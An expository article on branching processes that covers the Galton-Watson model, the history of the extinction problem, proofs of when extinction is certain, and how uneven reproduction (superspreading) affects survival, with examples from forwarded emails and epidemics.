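# Branching processes: when self-propagating processes die out or persist, and why types matter

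## Self-propagating processes and how a branching process describes them

A branching process is a mathematical model of a self-propagating process, meaning one whose members cause further members of the same process to exist. It follows a population one generation at a time. Each member produces a random number of new members and then drops out, and the new members do the same. Surnames passed down male lines roughly fit this description, as do infections, neutrons in a lump of uranium, and instructions that one AI agent copies into the input of the next. The mathematics is mostly about whether such a process dies out, and the simplest version needs only the probabilities of one member producing each possible number of new members.

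### A message that people forward

Forwarded email is a good first example because every step leaves a record. Iribarren and Moro (2011), in *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading*, tracked marketing campaigns in eleven European countries. A company invited people to recommend its newsletter to friends and offered a laptop as a lottery prize. Each recommendation carried a link with a code for its sender and receiver, so the server could reconstruct who sent the message to whom. 7,225 people started chains of recommendations after seeing an advertisement or a company email. The message then reached another 23,958 people, of whom 2,002 passed it on.

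Every person who has the message is a member of the process. The starter of a chain is generation 0, the people the starter wrote to are generation 1, the people they wrote to are generation 2, and so on. Generations count steps and have no fixed length in days. *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks* (Iribarren and Moro, 2007), an earlier analysis of the same campaigns, found that forwarders waited 1.5 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5 days, and that the slowest took 69 days.

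A member's offspring are the people to whom that member sent the message directly, and nobody further down. The offspring distribution is the list of probabilities $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ that one member has 0, 1, 2 or more offspring. For someone who received the email from a friend, $p_0$ was about 0.916, since only 8.36% of receivers forwarded it at all. Those who did forward it sent 2.96 messages on average. The mean of the whole distribution is the reproduction number, $m = \sum_k k\,p_k$, and here it comes to 0.0836 × 2.96, or about 0.25: it took four receivers to produce one new receiver. (Epidemiologists write $R$ for the same quantity, and measure it while people who could still catch the disease are plentiful.)

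A chain is extinct once some generation has no members. Nobody is left to forward anything, so extinction is permanent unless someone starts a new chain.

### The Galton-Watson process

The standard formal version is the Galton-Watson process. Write $Z_n$ for the number of members in generation $n$, and $X_{n,i}$ for the number of offspring of the $i$-th of them. Then

$$Z_0 = 1, \qquad Z_{n+1} = X_{n,1} + X_{n,2} + \dots + X_{n,Z_n},$$

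where every $X_{n,i}$ is an independent draw from one and the same offspring distribution. If $Z_n = 0$ the sum has no terms, and $Z_{n+1}$ is 0 as well.

It follows directly that the descendants of any one member form a new copy of the original process, with the same offspring distribution. It also follows that the population's future depends only on its current size, not on how it reached that size. The online notebook *Branching Processes* (2007) bases its whole argument about extinction on these two facts.

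The mean size of a generation takes two lines to work out. Suppose generation $n$ has exactly $z$ members. Each contributes $m$ offspring on average, so the next generation has $mz$ members on average. Averaging over the possible values of $z$ gives $E[Z_{n+1}] = m\,E[Z_n]$, and since $Z_0 = 1$,

$$E[Z_n] = m^n.$$

With $m = 0.25$, the fifth generation descended from one email receiver has about 0.001 members on average. With $m = 1.25$, the tenth generation has about 9.3. The process is subcritical when $m$ is below 1, critical when $m$ equals 1, and supercritical when $m$ is above 1.

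This derivation doesn't require the draws to be independent, because averages add either way. Siblings could all succeed or fail together and the mean would still be $m^n$, as long as each member's own mean stayed at $m$. The probability of extinction does depend on independence, so a correct forecast of average growth is poor evidence that a forecast of extinction will be correct.

### Where the model came from

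The theory began with an argument about why old families disappear. In March 1845 Jules Bienaymé, a French inspector general of finances, presented a short paper, *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles*, to a learned society in Paris. He considered a population in which each man has either two sons or none, with equal chances, so that the mean number of sons is 1. He calculated that about five of a hundred families would remain after 11 or 12 centuries, at three generations to the century. (The English translation reads "5th generation" here, which must be a slip for the 35th.) He also gave the right result for means below and above 1. His proof has never turned up, but Jagers (2009), in *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective*, reports that the historian Bernard Bru found a proof in a book Cournot published two years later, and thinks it plausible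 that Cournot was reproducing Bienaymé's argument.

Francis Galton came to the same question without knowing of this. Writers of his time had noticed that the families of eminent men tended to vanish, and some concluded that comfort and intellect reduce fertility. Alphonse de Candolle had objected that chance alone must extinguish many families. Galton explains in the preface to Watson and Galton's *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* that nobody could tell whether vanished surnames were a sign of falling fertility until somebody had worked out how many would vanish anyway. He tried the calculation by hand with 10,000 imaginary persons and gave up after a few steps. In 1873 he asked in the *Educational Times* what proportion of surnames would be extinct after $r$ generations, given the percentages of men with no adult son, one, two, and so on up to five. The first reply was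 wrong. The Reverend H. W. Watson then took up the problem at Galton's request, and their joint paper appeared in a journal volume for 1874–75.

Watson worked through two cases. In the first, a man has no son, one son or two sons with equal probability. The male population stays level on average, but 33%, 48%, 57%, 63% and 68% of surnames have disappeared after one, two, three, four and five generations. (Watson and Galton print about 64% for the fourth generation, a small error in a hand calculation.) In the second case, a man has up to five sons and 1.25 on average. The mean population grows more than ninefold in ten generations, yet Watson and Galton find that about 53% of surnames have disappeared by then. Both figures are correct. The mean counts extinct lines as zeros, so the lines surviving in the tenth generation must average about 20 members each. Watson then wrongly claimed that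 every surname must eventually disappear, even in a growing population.

The same problem came up again in several fields. In the 1920s, the geneticists R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane asked whether a new mutant gene survives its first generations, when only a few individuals carry it. The Danish telephone engineer Erlang raised the surname question again in 1929, and Steffensen, also Danish, solved it completely. Steffensen also proved that the mean size of a generation grows exponentially. According to Bacaër, in *Erlang and Steffensen on the extinction problem (1929–1933)*, this result connected random models of populations with the deterministic ones that demographers already used. Physicists later applied the model to neutrons, since each fission releases more of them. Jagers recounts that the Soviet authorities classified B. A. Sevastyanov's thesis on the subject while he was still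 writing it; a KGB officer took it out of a safe for him each morning, and he had to return it at five. Epidemiologists use the same model for the first generations of an outbreak. Golub and Jackson (2010) applied it to internet chain letters. Researchers find only some copies of a letter, and they count a letter as observed only if they recover a reasonably large part of its tree. A reproduction number estimated from such data without correction would therefore be based on a sample that favours successful chains.

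### Three assumptions

The equation for $Z_{n+1}$ rests on three assumptions. No real process satisfies any of them exactly, so it matters how far, and in which direction, a process departs from each one.

1. Members reproduce independently. What one member does has no influence on what another does, and no common cause moves them together. Jagers, who spent his career on these models, calls this proper as an idealisation but adds that it "obviously takes us far from reality".
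2. The offspring distribution does not change over time. The tenth generation draws from the same probabilities as the first.
3. Hosts do not run out. A host is whatever the process needs in order to make a new member: a person who hasn't yet had the message, a machine that isn't yet infected.

For the emails, there is some indirect evidence on the first assumption. If the message had circulated inside tight groups of friends, many chains would have looped back on themselves, but few did. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often two contacts of the same person are also in contact with each other, was 0.0048 in the chains that Iribarren and Moro recorded, against 0.156 in an ordinary email network of similar size. A tree is therefore a fair picture of who reached whom. The low clustering doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a news story that makes everybody keener to forward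 in the same week.

Watson stated the second assumption openly. He and Galton concede that it cannot be strictly correct, but expect fertility to change too slowly to upset any general conclusion. Bienaymé had already given a reason to doubt this. He reckoned that historical times span about 200 generations. Since families still exist, the mean must have been above 1, but if it had stayed there, the earth would have been far more crowded than it was. Even a mean of 1.05 multiplies a population by about 17,000 over 200 generations. Bienaymé concluded that the ratio between generations can't have been constant and must sometimes have been above 1 and sometimes below. On this view, a reproduction number measured over a short period may not hold at other times.

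His argument also bears on the third assumption, since the mean can fall when a growing population uses up what it lives on. The email campaigns never came near that point, because 31,183 people is a very small part of the population of eleven countries. A supercritical process always gets there if it survives long enough, because $m^n$ grows without limit and the supply of hosts is finite. The effective mean drops as more attempts reach people who already have the message. The Galton-Watson process is therefore a model of the early phase, and in a finite population "survives for ever" has to become "persists for some stated long period".

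Watson also treated all the sons in a generation as if they were born and died together. This simplification matters less. Overlapping generations change how long a line takes to die out, but whether it ever does depends only on how many offspring each individual has.

### Why one type may not be enough

The definition also requires all members to share one offspring distribution, and the email data break that rule. People who started chains sent 2.51 messages on average, while people who received the message sent about 0.25, counting the large majority who sent none. The averages also differed by country. By Iribarren and Moro's figures, the reproduction number among receivers was 0.154 in France and 0.397 in Spain, for the same offer and prize.

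A type is a class of members that share one offspring distribution, where the offspring may belong to other types. Types matter because the overall average can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 of 100 members average 0.15 offspring, the other 10 average 1.5, and each type produces only its own type. The pooled reproduction number is 0.285, which looks safely subcritical. The expected total falls for two generations, from 100 to 28.5 and then to 24.5, but then rises to 34 and 51 because nearly all the members now belong to the more prolific type. Each type's offspring distribution stays the same throughout, and only the mix of types changes.

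So the analyst has to know how many offspring each type has and what types they are. The reproduction matrix is a table of the mean number of offspring by type of parent and type of child, and it replaces the single number $m$ used here.

### Whether it lasts, how likely that is, and what it does meanwhile

Three questions about a self-propagating process have separate answers: whether it can last at all, how likely a given start is to lead to lasting spread if it can, and how much it does before it ends. People who call something "viral" or "contained" often conflate these questions.

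Whether a chain can go on indefinitely depends on whether the reproduction number is above or below 1. Iribarren and Moro found that it was below 1 in every country, so all of the email chains would eventually have died out, even if the company had never taken its web page down.

The second requires the whole offspring distribution. Jagers mentions that realistic patterns of human reproduction in historic times give a mean of 2 and an extinction probability of 0.75, so the population doubles each generation even though three in four lines die out. The extinction of one such line is very little evidence about whether the next will die out. The distribution is also harder to measure than the mean. *Branching Processes* explains that an analyst who has only the totals of a large growing population can estimate the mean and variance of the offspring distribution but not much else. The useful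 data are therefore offspring counts for individual members, like those the email server kept.

The third question is about size, because a process that is certain to die out can still grow large. When $m$ is below 1, the mean generation sizes $1 + m + m^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-m)$ members per start, which is 10 at $m = 0.9$ and 100 at $m = 0.99$. In the email chains, the starters sent more than later members did, so the average chain has $1 + 2.51/(1-m)$ members. Iribarren and Moro, using a slightly higher forwarding rate than in their later paper, calculated 4.39 from this formula and measured 4.34.

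The match is limited evidence for the model, because the formula holds for any set of finished chains in which the message reaches each person once, provided the averages come from those same chains. Everyone except a starter is somebody's offspring, and the formula follows from that count whether or not members pass the message on independently. The formula makes a real prediction when the averages come from the first days of a campaign, which is how Iribarren and Moro suggest using it. They also reproduced the full distribution of chain sizes, which is a harder test because that distribution depends on how the number of offspring varies between members.

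The largest chain reached 146 people, more than thirty times the average. Every chain was bound to die out, but the campaigns reached 31,183 people in total, mainly because over seven thousand people started one. The effect of a process also depends on what its members do. A forwarded newsletter offer takes up a few seconds of its receiver's time, while an infection with the same reproduction number can do far more harm.

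## When extinction is certain with one type

Whether a Galton-Watson process must die out depends only on its reproduction number $m$, with one exception. If $m$ is at most 1, extinction has probability 1. If $m$ is above 1, the process has some chance of lasting for ever. The exception is a process in which every member has exactly one offspring, so $m$ is 1 but the population never changes. Morand (2026), in *Multi-type Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments*, gives the theorem for any finite number of types, with the same exception, called "singular".

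When $m$ is below 1, extinction is certain. A generation that isn't empty has at least one member, so the chance that generation $n$ isn't empty is at most its mean size, $m^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. At $m = 0.9$, for example, a line has at most about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 generations. When $m$ is 1 or more, the bound is at least 1 and tells us nothing, so those cases require the whole offspring distribution.

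### From one generation to the next

The proof packs the offspring distribution into a single function, the generating function:

$$f(s) = p_0 + p_1 s + p_2 s^2 + p_3 s^3 + \dots$$

For $s$ between 0 and 1, $f(s)$ is the probability that all of a member's offspring fail in some way, if each fails independently with probability $s$. This is because $k$ offspring all fail with probability $s^k$. A member with no offspring counts as one whose offspring all fail.

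Now let "fail" mean that an offspring's own line dies out in time. Write $x_n$ for the probability that generation $n$ is empty, starting from one member, so that $x_0 = 0$. Generation $n$ is empty exactly when each of the founder's offspring has a line that is gone within $n-1$ generations. Each of those lines is a fresh copy of the whole process, so each is gone by then with probability $x_{n-1}$. Therefore

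$$x_n = f(x_{n-1}).$$

This gives $x_1 = f(0)$, $x_2 = f(f(0))$, and in general $x_n$ is $f$ applied $n$ times to 0. Bacaër (2008), in *Erlang, Steffensen et le problème de l'extinction (1930)*, credits this short argument to Erlang. The argument works because it splits the possibilities by the first generation, where the probabilities are the $p_k$. Splitting by the last generation would require the distribution of population size among lines that have survived so far, which *Branching Processes* rightly describes as a mess.

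Watson had reached the same equation through a longer calculation. He worked with the generating function of the $n$-th generation, which contains the probability of every possible population size. In his example, where each man has at most two sons, that function has 17 terms by the fourth generation. Finding only the extinction probability requires just one number per generation, computed from the previous one.

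### Which root is the extinction probability

A line that is extinct by one generation is still extinct in the next, so the $x_n$ never decrease. They can't exceed 1 either, so they approach a limit, and that limit is the extinction probability $q$. Since $f$ is continuous, letting $n$ grow on both sides of $x_n = f(x_{n-1})$ gives

$$q = f(q).$$

This doesn't yet identify $q$, because the probabilities $p_k$ add up to 1, so $s = 1$ solves $f(s) = s$ for every offspring distribution. Erlang saw that 1 is always a root and that a second root appears between 0 and 1 when $m$ is above 1, but he doesn't seem to have worked out which root was $q$. He sent the question to a Danish mathematics journal in 1929 and died the same year.

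In 1930, Steffensen published the result that $q$ is always the smallest root. To see why, take any root $r$ between 0 and 1. The sequence starts at $x_0 = 0 \le r$. If $x_{n-1} \le r$, then $x_n = f(x_{n-1}) \le f(r) = r$, because $f$ is increasing. Every term is therefore at most $r$, and so is the limit $q$. Since this holds for every root, $q$ is the smallest.

It remains to count the roots below 1. If $s$ is such a root, then $1 - s = 1 - f(s)$, and the right-hand side is the sum of the terms $p_k(1 - s^k)$. Dividing by $1 - s$, as Steffensen did, gives

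$$1 = p_1 + p_2(1 + s) + p_3(1 + s + s^2) + \dots$$

The right-hand side is the slope of a straight line drawn from the curve at $s$ to the point $(1, 1)$. It starts at $1 - p_0$ when $s = 0$ and climbs steadily towards $p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + \dots$, which is $m$. It climbs because the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, and the limit $m$ is also $f'(1)$, the slope of the curve at $s = 1$. If $m$ is at most 1, the right-hand side stays below 1 for every $s$ below 1, so there is no such root, and $q = 1$. If $m$ is above 1, the right-hand side starts no higher than 1 and ends above it, so it equals 1 exactly once, at $s = q$.

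The right-hand side climbs only if some member can have two or more offspring. If none can, it equals $p_1$ for every $s$, so it is 1 only in the exceptional process, where $p_1 = 1$. Every $s$ is then a root, and the smallest root, 0, is the correct extinction probability because the line never ends.

A graph shows all of this. In a square with sides running from 0 to 1, the diagonal goes from bottom left to top right. The curve $f$ starts on the left side at height $p_0$, bends upwards, and ends in the top right corner with slope $m$. If $m$ is at most 1, the curve stays above the diagonal until they meet in that corner. If $m$ is above 1, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at the corner, so it lies below the diagonal just before the end. If $p_0$ is also positive, the curve starts above the diagonal, so it must cross it on the way, at $q$. The $x_n$ form a staircase between the curve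 and the diagonal, going across from the curve to the diagonal, up to the curve, and across again. The steps shrink as the gap narrows, and they never pass the first point where the curve and the diagonal meet.

### An example by hand

Suppose a member has no offspring with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/4 and two with probability 1/2. Then $m = 1/4 + 2 \times 1/2 = 1.25$, and

$$f(s) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 s + \tfrac12 s^2.$$

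Setting $f(s) = s$ and multiplying by 4 gives $2s^2 - 3s + 1 = 0$, or $(2s - 1)(s - 1) = 0$. The roots are 1/2 and 1, so $q = 1/2$.

Starting from $x_0 = 0$, the iterates are 0.250, 0.344, 0.395, 0.427 and 0.448, and the tenth is 0.489. Near the limit of 1/2, the gap shrinks by about a quarter per generation, because the slope of $f$ there is 3/4. So nearly all the extinctions happen early. A line that still has members in the tenth generation has only about a 2% chance of ever dying out, compared with 50% when it began with the founder.

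With several founders, the process dies out only if all their lines do. If each line dies out with probability 1/2, the probability that all ten lines from ten founders die out is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. When $m$ is at most 1, extinction is certain for any finite number of founders, though having more of them delays it.

These figures depend on members reproducing independently, which allowed the proof to multiply the probabilities for separate lines. If a single random draw set the number of offspring for every member of a generation, each generation would have a 1/4 chance of being the last, and extinction would be certain.

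### Watson's mistake

Watson understood that the limit of his extinction probabilities had to satisfy $f(s) = s$. He wrote down this equation for a family of distributions that included his second example, in which a man has at most five sons and 1.25 on average, and gave the solution as 1. Bacaër suspects that he miscopied an expression from one line to the next. The equation has the root 1 for every offspring distribution, but Watson treated it as the only root and so concluded that all surnames disappear.

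He also thought the result was obvious. Watson and Galton argue that a lost surname never comes back and that "there is an additional chance of loss in every successive generation". Both statements are true when $p_0$ is positive, but they don't make extinction certain, because the additional chances can shrink fast enough to add up to less than 1. In the worked example above, they are 0.250, 0.094, 0.051, 0.032 and so on, which sum to 1/2.

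Watson's own table showed the same pattern. He and Galton remark that of every thousand names, 237 vanish in the first generation, 27 in the fifth and only 6 in the tenth, by which time the total has reached 533. Each generation's loss is then a little under four-fifths of the one before. If that continues, about 20 more names will be lost and the total will level off near 553. This agrees with the numerical solution of $f(s) = s$ for Watson's distribution, which is 0.553.

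The error lasted for decades. Galton reprinted the paper in *Natural Inheritance* (1889) and still listed "how all surnames tend to disappear" among its results. Karl Pearson summarised the work in his 1924 biography of Galton without noticing the error. Pontus Fahlbeck, who wrote a two-volume study of the Swedish nobility around 1900, did have doubts. According to Jagers, he saw that Watson's result contradicted his own finding that nothing forces noble families to die out. But he took the mathematics to be sound, and decided that calculations of this kind have "no power over reality".

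Bienaymé had published the right answer in 1845. He stated that when the mean is above 1, the probability of extinction approaches a finite limit, and that this limit is the root of the equation which makes no sense when the mean is below 1. This fits the second root of $f(s) = s$ exactly, because when $m$ is below 1 but some men have two or more sons, the curve meets the diagonal again only beyond $s = 1$, and no probability can be larger than 1. It is hard to see how he could have known this without solving the problem. *Bienaymé, Irénée-Jules* (2008), by Heyde and Seneta in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, calls his statement completely correct. But historians noticed his note only in the 1970s, so it played no part in correcting Watson.

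Haldane and Steffensen made the correction independently of Bienaymé. In 1927, Haldane used Gabriel Koenigs's 1883 theorem that repeated application of a function can settle only at a root where the function's slope is at most 1 in absolute value. At $s = 1$ the slope is $m$, so when $m$ is above 1 the iterates must settle at the other root. Heyde and Seneta consider Haldane's version completely correct, while Jagers calls it "basically right" and gives full credit only to Steffensen. Steffensen's argument does not rely on anyone else's theorem and covers every value of $m$. He learned of Watson's paper from a colleague in London only after publishing his own, and he compared the two in a French article of 1933.

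### The critical case

At $m = 1$ the mean size of every generation is 1, yet extinction is certain. The first example in Watson and Galton is puzzling in the same way, because surnames keep disappearing while the male population stays the same size. It looks as if the population must be made up of people who have no families.

The way out is to work out how slowly the surnames disappear. Let $u_n = 1 - x_n$ be the chance that a line still exists in generation $n$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the offspring distribution, which measures how widely the number of offspring varies between members. Near $s = 1$, a critical generating function is approximately

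$$f(1 - u) \approx 1 - u + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}u^2,$$

and therefore $u_{n+1} \approx u_n - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2} u_n^2$. Taking reciprocals turns this into $1/u_{n+1} \approx 1/u_n + \sigma^2/2$. So $1/u_n$ grows by about the same amount each generation, and for large $n$

$$P(Z_n > 0) \approx \frac{2}{\sigma^2 n}.$$

This is Kolmogorov's estimate, which holds for any critical process with a finite, non-zero variance. The chance of survival falls to zero far more slowly than the geometric decline when $m$ is below 1.

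Since the mean over all lines is 1 and the extinct lines contribute nothing, the lines that survive must average $1/u_n$ members each, or about $\sigma^2 n/2$. Bienaymé's example, with two sons or none at equal chances, has $\sigma^2 = 1$. The exact figures for 100 families that start with one man each come from the recursion for $x_n$:

| Generation | Families left, on average | Men per surviving family | Kolmogorov's estimate of families left |
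|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.9 | 7.2 | 20 |
| 35 | 4.9 | 20.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 53.2 | 2.0 |

In every row, the number of surviving families times their average size is 100, apart from rounding, so fewer and fewer families account for the same expected total. The expected size of any single family stays at 1 because survival becomes less likely as the average size of a surviving family grows. The estimate is poor at ten generations and fairly good by 35.

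The colony as a whole dies out too, since it consists of finitely many families. With 100 founders, the chance that nobody is left reaches one half after about 280 generations, which is more than nine thousand years at three generations per century. Even a single critical line has an infinite average lifetime, because the average is the sum of the survival probabilities over all generations, and these shrink like $2/n$, too slowly for the sum to be finite. So a process close to the threshold may be certain to die out eventually but still outlast any period an observer cares about.

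The extinction probability falls continuously from 1 as the mean rises above 1, although Bienaymé wrote of "a sort of discontinuity" in the formulas at that point. In Fisher's 1930 example, which Bacaër reproduces, a mutant gene whose carriers leave 1.01 copies on average has about a 2% chance of establishing itself.

### Extinction or growth without limit

In the Galton-Watson model, the population either dies out or grows without bound, with probability 1, so a line that escapes extinction can't settle at a moderate size. The only exception is the process in which everyone has exactly one offspring.

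This holds because the population can have any given size $k$ above zero only finitely often. If $p_0$ is positive, then each time there are $k$ members, there is a chance of $p_0^k$ that none of them has any offspring and the population dies out. So the chance of returning to size $k$ at least $j$ times is at most $(1 - p_0^k)^j$, which goes to zero as $j$ increases. If $p_0$ is zero, the population can never shrink, and it stays at $k$ only while every member has exactly one offspring. Since $p_1$ is below 1, some member eventually has more than one, and the population then stays above $k$.

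The same is true of every size from 1 up to any ceiling $K$, so after some generation the population is always either zero or above $K$. Since this holds for every $K$, a population that never dies out must grow without limit.

This gives a second and perhaps more intuitive proof that critical processes die out. Suppose a critical line had a 1% chance of growing without limit. Eventually it would have close to a 1% chance of exceeding 1,000 members, so its mean size would be near 10 or higher. But the mean is always 1. The same reasoning rules out any other positive chance.

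We assume that hosts never run out, so each member has the same offspring distribution however large the population is. This assumption rules out a stable intermediate size, because a population of a million has the same $m$ as a population of ten and nothing pushes it back. If $m$ instead falls below 1 when the population is large and rises above 1 when it is small, the population can hover around an intermediate size.

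Extinction may still be certain for such a population, because the argument about returning to size $k$ works whenever every size has some fixed chance of immediate extinction. But that chance can be tiny. If 100 members each have an independent 1/4 chance of leaving no offspring, the probability that they all do so in the same generation is $(1/4)^{100}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. The population is more likely to die out through smaller losses over several successive generations, but even that can take an extremely long time.

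## How likely, how long and how large: the effect of uneven reproduction

Processes with the same reproduction number can have very different chances of lasting. In the example worked by hand, members have up to two offspring, with a mean of 1.25, and a line dies out with probability 1/2. If every member instead has one offspring with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4, the mean is still 1.25, but extinction is impossible because every member reproduces. If members have five offspring with probability 1/4 and otherwise none, the mean is the same and the extinction probability is 0.89. The extinction probability can be made arbitrarily close to 1 without changing the mean. For example, if one member in a thousand has 1,250 offspring and the others have none, 99.9% of lines end with their founder.

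### Just above the threshold

When $m$ is only slightly above 1, the mean and the variance $\sigma^2$ are usually enough to estimate the chance of survival. Write $u = 1 - q$ for that chance. It is small near the threshold, so the first terms of the generating function around $s = 1$ are a good approximation:

$$f(1-u) \approx 1 - mu + \tfrac12 f''(1)\,u^2.$$

Here $f''(1)$ is the mean of $X(X-1)$, where $X$ is a member's number of offspring, and it equals $\sigma^2 + m(m-1)$. Since $q = f(q)$, the right-hand side must equal $1 - u$. Cancelling the 1s and dividing by $u$ gives $u \approx 2(m-1)/f''(1)$. Close to $m = 1$ the term $m(m-1)$ is negligible, so

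$$P(\text{survival}) \approx \frac{2(m-1)}{\sigma^2}.$$

Under this formula, doubling the variance in the number of offspring halves the chance of survival. *Finite-size scaling of survival probability in branching processes* (Garcia-Millan, Font-Clos and Corral, 2014) derives the formula in much this way. Geneticists call it Haldane's formula and use it to estimate the chance that a slightly advantageous mutation establishes itself.

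The approximation needs conditions on the offspring distribution. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2020) and *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2015), a model of bacteria evolving in a laboratory, both state it for distributions whose third moments stay bounded, which limits how likely very large broods can be. Van der Hofstad, Janson and Luczak (2016), in *Component structure of the configuration model*, use a weaker condition on the second moment. They also prove that the version with $f''(1)$ in the denominator never overstates the survival probability. That version is exact when nobody has more than two offspring. For the process with five offspring or none, it gives 0.10, compared with a true value of 0.11.

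If the variance is infinite, survival is much less likely than one would expect from $m - 1$. Van der Hofstad and colleagues work out the case where the chance of more than $x$ offspring falls off like $x^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 1 and 2. Survival then has a probability of order $(m-1)^{1/(\beta-1)}$. At $\beta = 1.5$ this is the square of $m - 1$, so making $m - 1$ ten times smaller makes survival about a hundred times less likely. Real members can't have unlimited offspring, so real variances are finite. But a high enough cap on offspring barely changes the chance of survival, and the usual formula can still be wrong by any factor.

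### Superspreading

The standard way to describe uneven reproduction starts from the Poisson distribution. A member has Poisson offspring if it makes many independent attempts to reproduce, each with a small chance of success. The variance then equals the mean. Now let members differ, so that each has its own expected number of offspring $\nu$, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean $m$ and shape parameter $k$. Given $\nu$, the Poisson generating function is $e^{-\nu(1-s)}$, and averaging it over the gamma distribution gives

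$$f(s) = \left(1 + \frac{m}{k}(1-s)\right)^{-k}.$$

This is the negative binomial distribution with dispersion parameter $k$. Its variance is $m + m^2/k$, so a small $k$ means very uneven reproduction. As $k$ grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson.

In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005) brought this model into epidemiology. They collected contact-tracing records for eight directly transmitted diseases and compared how well Poisson, geometric ($k = 1$) and negative binomial distributions fitted the number of people each case had infected. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, they estimated a reproduction number of 1.63 and a $k$ of 0.16. At those values, 73% of cases would each infect fewer than one person on average, and 6% would each infect more than eight. They concluded that such variation makes extinction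 more likely and outbreaks rarer but more explosive.

The table shows both effects at $m = 1.5$. The figures come from solving $f(s) = s$ and from applying $f$ ten times to 0.

| Offspring distribution | Variance | Members with no offspring | Extinction probability | Mean size of generation 10, if not empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.5 | 22% | 0.42 | 99 |
| Negative binomial, $k = 1$ | 3.75 | 40% | 0.67 | 171 |
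| Negative binomial, $k = 0.1$ | 24 | 76% | 0.93 | about 830 |

The last column is the overall mean for generation 10, $1.5^{10}$ or about 58, divided by the share of lines that survive to that generation, which is 7% for $k = 0.1$. The near-critical formula is only a rough guide this far from the threshold. It gives survival probabilities of 0.67 for Poisson offspring and 0.04 for $k = 0.1$, while the true values are 0.58 and 0.07. At $m = 1.05$, it is within about 6% of the true values for both.

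*Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports a $k$ of about 0.1 for the original SARS-CoV-2 virus and 0.26 for MERS. It adds that a small $k$ roughly equals the share of infected people who cause 80% of new infections. The forwarded emails spread even more unevenly. If their offspring distribution were negative binomial, a mean of 0.25 and 91.6% of receivers forwarding nothing would imply a $k$ of about 0.05. The same parameter can describe AI agents that pass instructions to one another.

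But $k$ is hard to measure, because a case with no recorded infections may have infected nobody or only people whom the tracers missed. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* reports estimates of $k$ that leave out every case at the end of a chain. These are about ten times as high as the estimates that include such cases, with a median of 0.87 for SARS. Leaving them all out surely overcorrects, since some really infected nobody, but it shows how strongly estimates of $k$ depend on the treatment of zeros. The choice of distribution matters too. Most of the studies in the review *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* assume a negative binomial, and the review cites a warning that a wrong assumption can distort the estimated mean and variance when offspring numbers are very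 uneven. Uncertainty in $k$ matters because, at $m = 1.5$, moving $k$ from 0.1 to 1 raises the chance of survival from one in fifteen to one in three.

### Many attempts

Independent introductions act like separate founders, so $n$ of them all die out with probability $q^n$. With $m = 1.5$ and $k = 0.1$, a single introduction fails 93% of the time, ten all fail with probability 0.50, and fifty all fail with probability 0.03. The first success takes about 15 introductions on average. A 99% chance of at least one success requires 66 introductions, compared with six for Poisson offspring with the same mean.

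Past failures are therefore weak evidence of safety when reproduction is uneven. Ten failures in a row would nearly rule out a Poisson process with $m = 1.5$, which produces such a run about once in 6,000 trials, but would be little evidence against a process with the same mean and $k = 0.1$, which produces such a run half the time.

The same calculation applies to members alive at the same time, since each starts its own line. *Probability of early infection extinction depends linearly on the virus clearance rate* describes simulations of a virus spreading between cells, in which infection either died out almost at once or took off. For most clearance rates, extinction virtually never happened once five to ten cells had been infected. That agrees with Poisson offspring at $m = 1.5$, where the lines of five members all die out with probability 0.013. But the number of members needed to make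 extinction unlikely depends on how unevenly they reproduce. With $k = 0.1$ at the same mean, the lines of ten living members still have an even chance of all dying out, and it takes sixty-six members to bring the risk down to 1%.

### Below the threshold: size and duration

Let $T$ be the total number of members in a line, including the founder. For $m$ below 1, its mean is $1/(1-m)$, the sum of the mean generation sizes. The mean doesn't depend on how unevenly members reproduce, but the spread around it does. Splitting a line by its first generation gives a variance of $\sigma^2/(1-m)^3$, which becomes very large as $m$ approaches 1. At $m = 0.95$ with Poisson offspring, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 87.

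The full distribution of sizes comes from a counting argument that *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* uses for "stuttering" chains, meaning those that end by themselves. In a chain with one founder and $c$ members in all, the $c$ members must have produced exactly $c - 1$ offspring between them. Only a fraction $1/c$ of the ways to arrange those offspring counts makes a chain that doesn't end too early, so

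$$P(T = c) = \frac{1}{c}\,P(X_1 + \dots + X_c = c-1).$$

In a thousand separate introductions with $m = 0.95$ and Poisson offspring, every line will die out. By this formula, about 390 lines end with the founder, but about 40 reach at least 100 members and one or two reach at least 1,000. The expected total across all lines is 20,000 members, and the 4% of lines that reach 100 account for over 60% of them.

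Some of these lines also last a long time. The chance that a line is still alive falls by a nearly constant factor $m$ per generation once the first few generations have passed. Iterating $f$ gives 12% for generation 10, 0.8% for generation 50 and 0.06% for generation 100. Of the thousand lines, about eight outlast 50 generations, and there is roughly an even chance that at least one reaches generation 95. For processes just below the threshold, Garcia-Millan and colleagues approximate the chance of reaching a late generation $L$ as

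$$\frac{2(1-m)}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-L(1-m)}.$$

The factor in front is the near-critical survival formula with the sign of $m - 1$ reversed, so high variance makes long survival less likely below the threshold too. With $k = 0.1$ and $m = 0.95$, the chance of reaching generation 50 is only 0.08%. The mean size of each generation is the same for every $k$, so lines that reach generation 50 have about 93 members in it on average, compared with 10 for Poisson offspring. Individual lines vary widely around these averages, because near $m = 1$ the size of a generation that isn't empty roughly follows an exponential distribution. *Exponential approximation for the nearly critical Galton-Watson process* (2010) gives error bounds for this result. Under that distribution, about 39% of surviving lines are less than half the average size, and 5% are more than three times the average.

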